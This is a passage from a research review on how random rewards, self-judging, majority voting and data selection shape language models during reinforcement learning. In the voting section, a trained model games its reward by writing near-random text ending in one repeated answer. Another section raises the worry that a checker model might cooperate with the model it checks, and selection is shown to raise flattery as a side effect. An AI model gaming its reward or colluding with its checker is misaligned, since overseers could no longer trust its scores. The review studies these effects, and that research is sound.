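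With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel while R, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8, only the upward ones. Clipping therefore pulls a token that passes either limit back towards its old probability, but common tokens have more room to rise. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to meet the upper limit, which is impossible, while one with a probability of 0.02 meets it at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that this gradually concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. Like truncation, clipping is a transmission bias because it depends on the model's own probabilities and not on correctness.

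The example is incomplete, because the lower limit also keeps the rare token from falling far below 0.016. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that the two limits have opposite effects on variety under random rewards, so their net effect has to be measured. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested it on a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, whereas the plain policy gradient had no such tendency.

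Even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. At that point, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%, roughly half of the actual gain.

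A change of habit can therefore improve accuracy without new knowledge. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points without any training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. If clipping strengthens whatever a model already does, it helps only models with useful habits. Habits other than writing code can also be useful. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model gained from noisy rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle while almost never using code.

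### Removing the clip

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, by switching it off in the program, enlarging the batch for each update, or collecting fewer answers at a time. With either of the last two changes, each set of collected answers is used for only one update, so R is always 1 and never reaches a limit. Averaged over several random seeds, accuracy rose with clipping but did not rise meaningfully without it.

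This supports their explanation, but not conclusively. The runs with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The runs without clipping varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy.

Oertell and colleagues compared update rules on the same model under random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with two methods that follow the true policy gradient closely, but changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that also clips. GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another, which looks more like amplified noise than a consistent bias.

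*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite conclusion about clipping. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell when clipping was used. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed.

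They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a new random direction each time, so it builds up slowly, like drift. A correction that always pointed the same way could add up to the same size after about 300 updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs made about 2,400.

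Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If n of the 16 answers are right, correct rewards would give those answers a total push of n(16 − n)/16, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This push is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models lose less when random rewards remove it. But the expected push from random rewards is zero whatever n is, so the argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

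### Leaked tests and low starting scores

A different explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem on a benchmark released later. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

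Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. But on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data was collected, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

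The starting score of 49.4% is also questionable. Qwen's base models do much better without the chat template (the standard markers around a user's message), and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to that level. Shao and colleagues got 68.8% from the untrained model by putting meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, which is within about two points of the score after 300 steps of training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues', and found that most understated their models' starting scores.

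These objections weaken the claim that random rewards taught Qwen any mathematics, but they don't explain why the model's behaviour changed in a useful direction under the standard prompt, since a random reward doesn't favour useful changes.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

The newest experiments avoid leaked tests by using newly generated arithmetic word problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training. At the end of general pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Random rewards raised this by 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5. A version saved after another 5 billion tokens of more specialised text solved 13.5% before training with rewards, and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

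The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. This version was also the best of twelve from that stage of training. Across the twelve, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Noise can raise average accuracy even if it favours neither direction, because a model that starts at 13.5% has little room to fall. Suppose noise raises the log-odds of a right answer by 3 in half the runs and lowers them by 3 in the other half. Accuracy then ends at 76% or 1%, and the average is 38%, although the average log-odds haven't changed. The example doesn't match the real runs exactly, since the unsuccessful ones stayed near their starting point, but it shows that a higher average doesn't prove a bias.

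Mao and colleagues also trained the two versions on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version gained 0.6. With answers written by the later version, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. The quality of the answers therefore can't fully explain the gains, which must also depend on the model being trained.

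In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random tokens gave the model no problem to solve, so it can't have improved by learning from right answers. Training may have strengthened habits that the instruction brings out, such as giving a final answer in the expected form, but Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

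The dispute is unresolved in late 2026. Shao and colleagues initially left the mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends random rewards as a control for other studies. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

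### Learning from wrong answers

Wrong answers can also serve as training text, and here it matters who wrote them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability ρ. Let g_right and g_wrong be the average gradients of log p(y) over its own right and wrong answers. The zero-gradient identity then becomes

ρ × g_right + (1 − ρ) × g_wrong = 0.

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so a small step of training a model on only its own wrong answers to a question should make it less accurate on that question. This doesn't have to hold for another model's answers, so the learner can pick up better habits from both the right and the wrong ones.

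In several of the favourable results, the training text came from a stronger model than the one being trained. *Shape of Thought* (2025) shows that a stronger model's reasoning can be better training text than human solutions, even when it ends in wrong answers. Neither this nor the similar earlier result with R1's wrong solutions tests training a model on its own outputs.

In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 reasoning traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for one trained only on the 421 traces that ended correctly. This doesn't show that wrong answers are better to train on than right ones, because the larger set also contained every correct trace and the filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse when trained only on traces with wrong answers to reading-comprehension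 questions.

When a model answers wrongly, its reasoning usually contains errors throughout, not just at the end. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a manual check of 601 wrong-answer traces from a model trained with GRPO. About 94% contained at least one of six common kinds of error, and early errors typically carried through to the end.

Rewards for wrong answers are the closest test that uses a model's own text. When Wu and colleagues rewarded every wrong answer and no right ones on their fresh arithmetic problems, Qwen's accuracy fell quickly, as the equation predicts. The incorrect reward in *Spurious Rewards* did raise accuracy, though the large gains came on older tests. That reward favoured one plausible answer over all others, including unfinished ones, so it could strengthen useful habits across many questions even while teaching the wrong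 answer to each.

### An experiment that could decide

OLMo-2 supports the selection view, because it learned far more from correct rewards (79.5 points) than from random ones (4.3). Supporters of that view can't claim, however, that a model improves only when the reward carries information. For the imitation view, there is good evidence that the learner and the update rule matter, but no agreed mechanism by which random rewards push a model in a consistent direction. Population geneticists would call random rewards a source of drift, which fits the wide spread between runs, and would treat any bias from clipping as a separate effect to measure.

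The version of OLMo-2 that gained 26.8 points would be a good model to test, because it responds strongly to random rewards and fresh problems rule out leaked answers. Researchers could train it with coin-toss rewards under three update rules: a plain policy gradient with one update per batch, GRPO with eight updates and clipping, and the same GRPO setup without clipping. All three would need the same total number of updates and at least 20 runs each. The main measure should be the average change in the log-odds of a right answer, since average accuracy can rise through noise alone.

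If only the clipped runs moved in the same direction, clipping would be the cause. If the runs under both GRPO versions did, the cause would more likely be the repeated updates on old answers or another feature they share. If the runs under the plain policy gradient all rose, that would suggest a bias in the learner itself. If the runs scattered widely around zero under all three rules, drift would be the best explanation. A fourth group with correct rewards and the plain policy gradient would show how much the information in those rewards adds when the update rule stays the same.

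## Models that judge their own outputs

A model's judgment of its own outputs carries less information about which are right than an answer key does, but more than a coin toss. The judgment may track quality well, but it relies only on information already in the model. Selecting outputs this way might therefore improve the model, or it might only concentrate its outputs on what it already tends to write.

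### Self-rewarding language models

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write replies and score them itself. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a reply. The model then used a fixed prompt to judge each reply, giving a short justification and a score out of five. A reply earned one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality without padding.

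For each new prompt, the model wrote four replies and scored each one three times. Yuan and colleagues paired the replies with the highest and lowest average scores, dropped ties, and trained the model on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimisation. They count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on seed data, so only the second and third used the model's own scores.

| | Iteration 1 (seed data) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
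|---|---|---|---|
| New self-judged pairs | 0 | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average reply length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with people on which of two replies is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 judged the models' replies against GPT-4 Turbo's. Replies more than doubled in length, and judges tend to rate longer replies higher, so length may explain some of the improvement. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models. This makes it less likely that the improvement reflects a quirk of GPT-4, but people may also prefer longer replies. The models improved little at mathematics and reasoning.

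Without the evaluation examples, the model usually gave replies a score of 4, so few pairs of replies had different scores. The first round produced only 541 pairs, and the later models were much weaker. The variance rule predicts this, because selection has no effect when all replies get the same score.

### Training only on the top scores

Another arm of the experiment used selection without preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 replies that the model had scored 5 out of 5 to the seed data, then trained a model on the combined set by ordinary imitation. This model won 29% of its comparisons with a model trained only on the human-written replies, and lost 30%. They found no configuration in which this approach helped.

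The most likely reason is that a perfect score carried little information. When the seed-trained model gave a reply 5 out of 5, people had ranked that reply first for its prompt only 41.5% of the time. Choosing at random would have picked the top reply about 35% of the time, since the test prompts had an average of 2.85 replies each. The same model was much better at comparing two replies to one prompt, agreeing with people 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Preference pairs use this stronger signal. Requiring a score of 5 may also have favoured easy prompts over good replies.

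The result shows that a filter can do nothing useful. The two arms also used different losses, and Yuan and colleagues did not try pairs with shuffled labels, so the result doesn't prove that the pairs worked because of their labels. But the zero-gradient identity implies that shuffled labels should cancel out on average at the start of training, so the steady change across iterations probably came from the judge's preferences, which may have included a preference for length.

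### When the judge changes with the model

Later methods are meant to make the model's judgments more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of its reasoning, because earlier versions did poorly in mathematics. It also describes an extension in which the model judges its own judgments. Another method, CREAM, compares the rankings from successive rounds and gives more weight to pairs on which the rankings agree.

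Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how reliable the verdicts need to be. They used GPT-5 as an outside judge and trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds to answer safely. At the start, 89.9% of its answers were good, and its verdicts on them agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Training raised the share of good answers to 92.2%. They then repeated the experiment after reversing some of the verdicts that had agreed with GPT-5. When initial agreement was 80.6%, the share of good answers barely changed. At 72.1% agreement, it fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0%, it fell to 11.6%.

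Overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness when most answers are good. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time without favoring good answers over bad ones. Suppose the original judge approved 92% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, which gives an agreement of 84.8%. Reversing 15% of its correct verdicts lowers the agreement to 72.1%. The judge now approves 78% of good answers and 83% of bad ones, so it selects for bad answers even though most of its verdicts are still correct. This may be why training needs different levels of agreement for different models and tasks.

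A control experiment measured how much damage the loop itself does. After an identical first update, one arm kept the original judge and the other used the latest model as the judge. When initial agreement was 72.1%, the share of good answers fell by a further 0.1 percentage points with the original judge and 12.8 points with the changing one. When initial agreement was 17.0%, the further falls were 6.0 and 48.8 points. Most of the later decline therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the model.

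### Selection by majority vote

For questions with short answers, a model can also select by majority vote. It attempts the same problem many times, and the most common final answer counts as correct.

Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. If it makes 15 attempts and the most common answer is chosen, the right answer wins about 79% of the time. On a second problem, the model is right 30% of the time, gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, and spreads the remaining 25% over many other answers. With 15 attempts, the right answer wins only about 20% of the time, while the common wrong answer wins about 70% of the time.

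If training rewards the most common answer until the model gives no other, accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on the first problem and falls from 30% to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 45% to 50%. But pass@16 drops from nearly 100% to 50%, because the original model would almost certainly have solved both problems within 16 attempts, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Voting does more than lowering the temperature would, because it counts together different solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose one wrong solution has a probability of 20%, sixty correct solutions have 1% each, and twenty more wrong ones, all with different answers, also have 1% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions and rescaling them would give the first wrong solution 83%. A vote favours the right answer, which has 60% in total, so self-selection can use information that no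 single output reveals.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and those that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1. Each training step used a new vote among the latest model's answers. After training on MATH or on old AIME problems, average accuracy on three other competition sets peaked at roughly double its starting level, about as high as when the rewards came from an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of some 17,000 problems, accuracy rose equally fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed.

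The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, since identical answers always agree. The early gains are weaker evidence of the vote's effect, because the same model also improved with coin-toss rewards. The collapse can't be explained as something coin-toss rewards would also produce, since the model ended up doing exactly what the vote rewards.

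Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse over three passes, even when they identified the easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself. In another experiment, they took all the votes from the original model before training and stored the winning answers as fixed labels. Training on these labels was stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with live votes did at its best. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the labels did far less harm when the model being trained couldn't change them.

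### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, add a novelty reward to majority voting. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives majority answers a reward between 0.5 and 1 and other valid answers a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, answers whose reasoning differs more from the rest get a higher reward, but a minority answer never gets a higher reward than a majority answer. The method also adds an entropy bonus and raises the upper clipping limit, so rare successes can become more common before clipping stops them.

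The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote, on MATH | 12.1% | 23.2% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| EVOL-RL, on MATH | 20.7% | 47.6% | 17.5% | 39.9% |
| Majority vote, on AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL, on AIME 2024 | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

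In the fourth row, the model solves 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems (5 of 30) whether it has one attempt or 16. It has settled on one answer to each problem it trained on, as in the two-problem example. EVOL-RL raised both the one-attempt and 16-attempt scores above the original model's without an answer key.

Novelty is only part of the explanation. When the model trained on 500 MATH problems, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on AIME 2024 itself, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 by only 5.3 points, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it by 9.5 points and returned pass@1 to its original 10.0%.

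A higher pass@16 also doesn't prove that the model learned to solve new problems. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 5% per attempt, pass@16 rises from 15% to 56%, even though the original model could already solve it in a few hundred attempts.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) offer a general theory of self-judged training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They describe this training as sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the outputs that the model itself scores highest. A fully sharpened model always gives its top-scoring output. They acknowledge that self-training can't create information the model lacks, but the model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Their central assumption is that judging an output is easier than generating a good one.

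A simple way for a model to score its own output is to use the log-probability of the whole text. A model can easily compute this score for a text it is given, but finding its most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss that text. Suppose a model starts its reply with A 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways. It starts with B the other 40% of the time, and then continues in one particular way 90% of the time. Choosing the most probable first token gives A, but each full reply that starts with A has a probability of only 6%, compared with 36% for the most probable reply that starts with B.

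Formally, a model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the original model's most probable outputs a total probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. Reinforcement learning can move a model towards this state. With log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the best new distribution is

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β),

which amounts to a lower temperature for whole outputs. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that recomputes this reward from the latest model in each round. If β is 1, every round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Two answers that start at 60% and 40% reach 69% and 31% after one round, and 96% and 4% after three.

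The theory predicts that sharpening improves a model only where its highest-scoring outputs are also good. Filtered imitation also requires coverage, which means that the original model must produce its best output often enough for the samples to include it. If that output has a probability of 1%, a set of 50 samples has a 39% chance of including it. If the probability is 0.01%, the chance falls to 0.5%. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this requirement by exploring as the model changes.

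They tested the first prediction without training. Seven models each wrote 50 answers per question on six tasks, and the researchers kept the most probable answer. This beat greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and task. Some gains were large, such as Mistral-7B's 26% relative improvement on MATH, but GPT-3.5 got worse on four of the six tasks. Greedy decoding is a demanding baseline because it is already a rough form of sharpening. Even so, a model's own probability is an unreliable measure of answer quality.

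The generation-verification gap, which Song and colleagues formalised in 2024, rests on the same assumption. Shafayat and colleagues describe the gap as positive when correct solutions are hard to produce but easy to check. One way to measure it is to reweight a model's outputs by its own verdicts and see how much their average quality rises. By the Price equation, the rise is the covariance between weight and quality. If a model is right half the time and approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, two-thirds of the approved answers are right, so the gap is 16.7 percentage points. If it later approves 90% of both kinds, the gap is zero and self-selection stops helping, however many mistakes remain.

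### Whether rewarded training goes beyond the original model

If an answer key only makes existing solutions more common, a model's own verdicts seem unlikely to do more. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued in 2025 that an answer key does only this, based on comparisons of models before and after training with verified rewards. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The original models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did expand the set of problems a model could solve.

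A smaller check supports this account for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but solved afterward. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper adds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

The evidence that the curves cross is weaker than it looks. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine public models, including four from the original debate, and checked whether each was reliably better at some small k and reliably worse at some larger one. One model narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. Length limits also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, while a trained version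 of it did so in 12.2%.

On 1,060 fresh problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Yang found real crossovers in two models with 1.5 billion parameters but no supported loss in two with 7 billion. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had locked the model into repeating a wrong answer. For example, the original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Where this lock-in did not occur, problems that the original model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the original model rarely solves.

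Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the solutions less varied. On two benchmarks, increasing the number of passes through the data from 5 to 20 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered its pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Penalising failures makes this possible because it shifts probability towards answers the model hasn't sampled.

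Chen and colleagues also report that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence, because a problem with a 0.1% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a few such problems will appear to become solvable by luck.

Experiments that control which skills a model is trained on give a clearer answer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them the combination f(g(x)), which they had never seen. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from the training set every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with longer versions of that pattern. The model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before training, it could also write them, but very rarely for the right puzzles, even with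 512 times the usual number of attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that such combinations emerge when the model has already learned the component skills.

Richer feedback can take a model further. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models failed every attempt at some families of programming tasks, but suddenly mastered them when training began with detailed rewards and later switched to pass-or-fail rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* instead adds a little imitation of a teacher. In each of three rounds, the model trains on worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve, then undergoes ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

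Rewarded training can therefore give a model abilities that the original lacked in practice. If a solution's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, the chance of finding it in 256 samples (pass@256) rises from 0.03% to nearly 100%, which for any practical purpose is a new ability. The model hasn't gone beyond the original in a literal sense, since a softmax gives every possible text some probability. Training also still needs a source for the component skills and for the information about which combinations work.

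Sharpening a model toward its own most probable outputs doesn't reproduce these gains. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a sampling method that approximates raising the probability of each whole output to the fourth power. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning with an answer key raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, sharpening brought no consistent gain, but reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampler often failed to finish long answers, so exact sharpening might have done better.

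Most of the AIME gain came from changing a small share of tokens. Zhang and colleagues let the original model write the text but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, so most of the accuracy gain didn't depend on making the outputs less varied.

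### Whether selection must come from outside

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't reliably select its own training data. A coherent output can be false, and they expect a second model used as a checker to end up cooperating with the first. They therefore want selection to depend on the real consequences of a model's actions, measured outside the model and hard for it to manipulate.

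An experiment tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a simulated computer network. Each copy wrote and ran code to free up storage space, and training kept only the attempts that gained space. The three copies went through 13 versions each, but trained on different selections of past data. The table gives the average space gained per run in separate tests.

| Line | Training data for later versions | Version 1 | Version 10 | Version 13 |
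|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier rounds | 5.2 GB | 26.1 GB | 25.6 GB |
| Miri | The three latest rounds | 5.7 GB | 14.7 GB | 14.9 GB |
| Katalin | The three best-performing rounds | 7.3 GB | 18.9 GB | 9.5 GB |

Terese and Miri show that outside selection can support improvement over many rounds, but it isn't enough by itself, because the Katalin line lost most of its gains under the same rule. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the loss to combining strategies that worked separately but not together. Versions 12 and 13 trained on the same three rounds of data and performed about equally well (9.8 and 9.5 GB), so the second result is closer to a repeat of the first than to the continuing decline that Dodgson and colleagues describe. This suggests that the mix of data caused the drop, rather than an unlucky training run.

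The experiment can't show that outside selection is necessary, because no line trained on all attempts or on attempts selected by the model itself. Other results suggest that it isn't strictly necessary. EVOL-RL improved models using only their own votes and measures of novelty, and Lee and Liang's self-checks improved programming where unfiltered training had harmed it.

The argument is stronger for loops that run for a long time. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the less independent a reward is of the model, the more the gains depend on what the model could already do and on flaws in the evaluator that it can exploit. Results with stored votes and frozen judges suggest that a reward can be independent without coming from an outside source. Both come from the model, but later training can't alter them, and in the experiments with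 Llama and Qwen that was enough to prevent most of the collapse. But they also can't improve, so a model that outgrows its frozen judge needs a better one.

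## Side effects of selection on traits it does not target

A filter can change traits it doesn't measure if those traits are more common in the outputs that pass. The self-rewarding models whose replies more than doubled in length may be an example, because nobody asked for longer replies. The effect is easy to calculate for two traits, but it is hard to distinguish from other causes in experiments, mainly because few researchers have trained a comparison model on unselected outputs.

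### Flattery that travels with length

Suppose half of a model's replies are long. The model flatters the user in 20% of its long replies and 10% of its short ones, so 15% of its replies are flattering overall. A rater who likes detail and is indifferent to flattery passes 60% of the long replies and 40% of the short ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 300 long ones pass, 60 of them flattering, and 200 short ones pass, 20 of them flattering. In total, 80 of the 500 replies that pass are flattering, or 16%.

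If the model learns each filtered set fully, the odds of a long reply multiply by 1.5 every round.

| Round | Long replies | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 16.9% |
| 6 | 91.9% | 19.2% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 19.9% |

A model that wrote only long replies would flatter in 20% of them, so flattery can't rise above 20% unless the rate within long replies changes.

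In the Price equation, the first round's rise of one point is the covariance between weight and flattery, so it counts as selection even though the rater ignored flattery. Because flattering replies pass 53% of the time and the others 49%, someone auditing the filter could wrongly conclude that it slightly favors flattery itself. If they applied the reweighting update round after round, they would predict that half of all replies flatter after 23 rounds. That prediction fails because the advantage of flattering replies disappears along with the short replies.

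### Correlated response

Animal breeders know this effect as correlated response. When they selected dairy cows for milk yield, the cows also became less fertile. For a selected trait X and another trait Y, the usual formula is

response in Y = response in X × (genetic covariance of X and Y) / (genetic variance of X).

In the example, the ratio is 0.1, the difference between the two rates of flattery. The share of long replies rises by 10 percentage points, so the rate of flattery rises by one point.

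The covariance has to be genetic because animals can also resemble each other for reasons they don't pass on, such as good pasture. For a language model, the prompt is the equivalent of the pasture. Suppose the model always writes at length about poems and briefly about business plans, and flatters poets more. A filter that favors long replies then fills 60% of the training set with poems, and flattery in that set rises to 16%. But the model learns only to do what it already did for each prompt, so on the original mix of prompts it still flatters 15% of the time. The rate of flattery changes only if long and short replies to the same prompt differ in how often they flatter.

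Genetic correlations have two main sources. In linkage, two genes sit close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together, though breeding can eventually separate them. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. A developer can correct the counterpart of linkage by editing the training set, since dropping six of the 80 flattering replies brings their share back to 15%. The counterpart of pleiotropy lies in the model's parameters. If the same internal features produce both long replies and praise, training on long replies without any flattery could still raise the rate of flattery within each group and take the total past 20%, and inspecting the training set would not reveal this.

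### Data selectors against a random draw

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* did include an unselected control. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on parts of a pool of about 300,000 instructions and answers, using three random seeds. One selector kept examples that the current model predicted poorly (high loss), another kept examples with high quality scores, and a third kept a semantically diverse set. The control drew examples at random up to the same number of tokens. The table gives the results when each selector kept 10% of the pool.

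| Selector | Task score | Answer length (tokens) | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 184 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 202 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 207 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 189 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Quality, with traits balanced | 71.4 | 190 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

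The high-loss and quality selectors produced models with nearly the same task score, but the models' refusal rates for harmful requests differed by 8 points.

The make-up of the selected data explains some of the shifts. Answers that agree with the user's premise were 31% more common in the high-loss selection than in the whole pool, 22% more common in the quality selection and 6% more common in the diverse one. Sycophancy errors rose by 3.8, 2.1 and 0.7 points respectively over the random control. The rise was about a tenth of a point for each percent increase in such answers, much as the formula for correlated response would predict.

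The high-loss selection contained 25% more refusal language than the pool, but the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests than the control did, and more harmless ones. "Refusal" is a coarse label that probably covers different traits, so the make-up of the data doesn't always predict even the direction of a change.

The last row shows results with an added penalty for selecting a set whose answer length, refusals and agreement differ from the pool's. The penalty removed most of the side effects and lowered the task score by 0.2 points. Breeders similarly use a restricted selection index to improve one trait while holding another constant. Balancing only the topics barely reduced the growth in answer length, while balancing style as well removed about two-thirds of it. This suggests that answers did not grow longer mainly because selection favored different topics.

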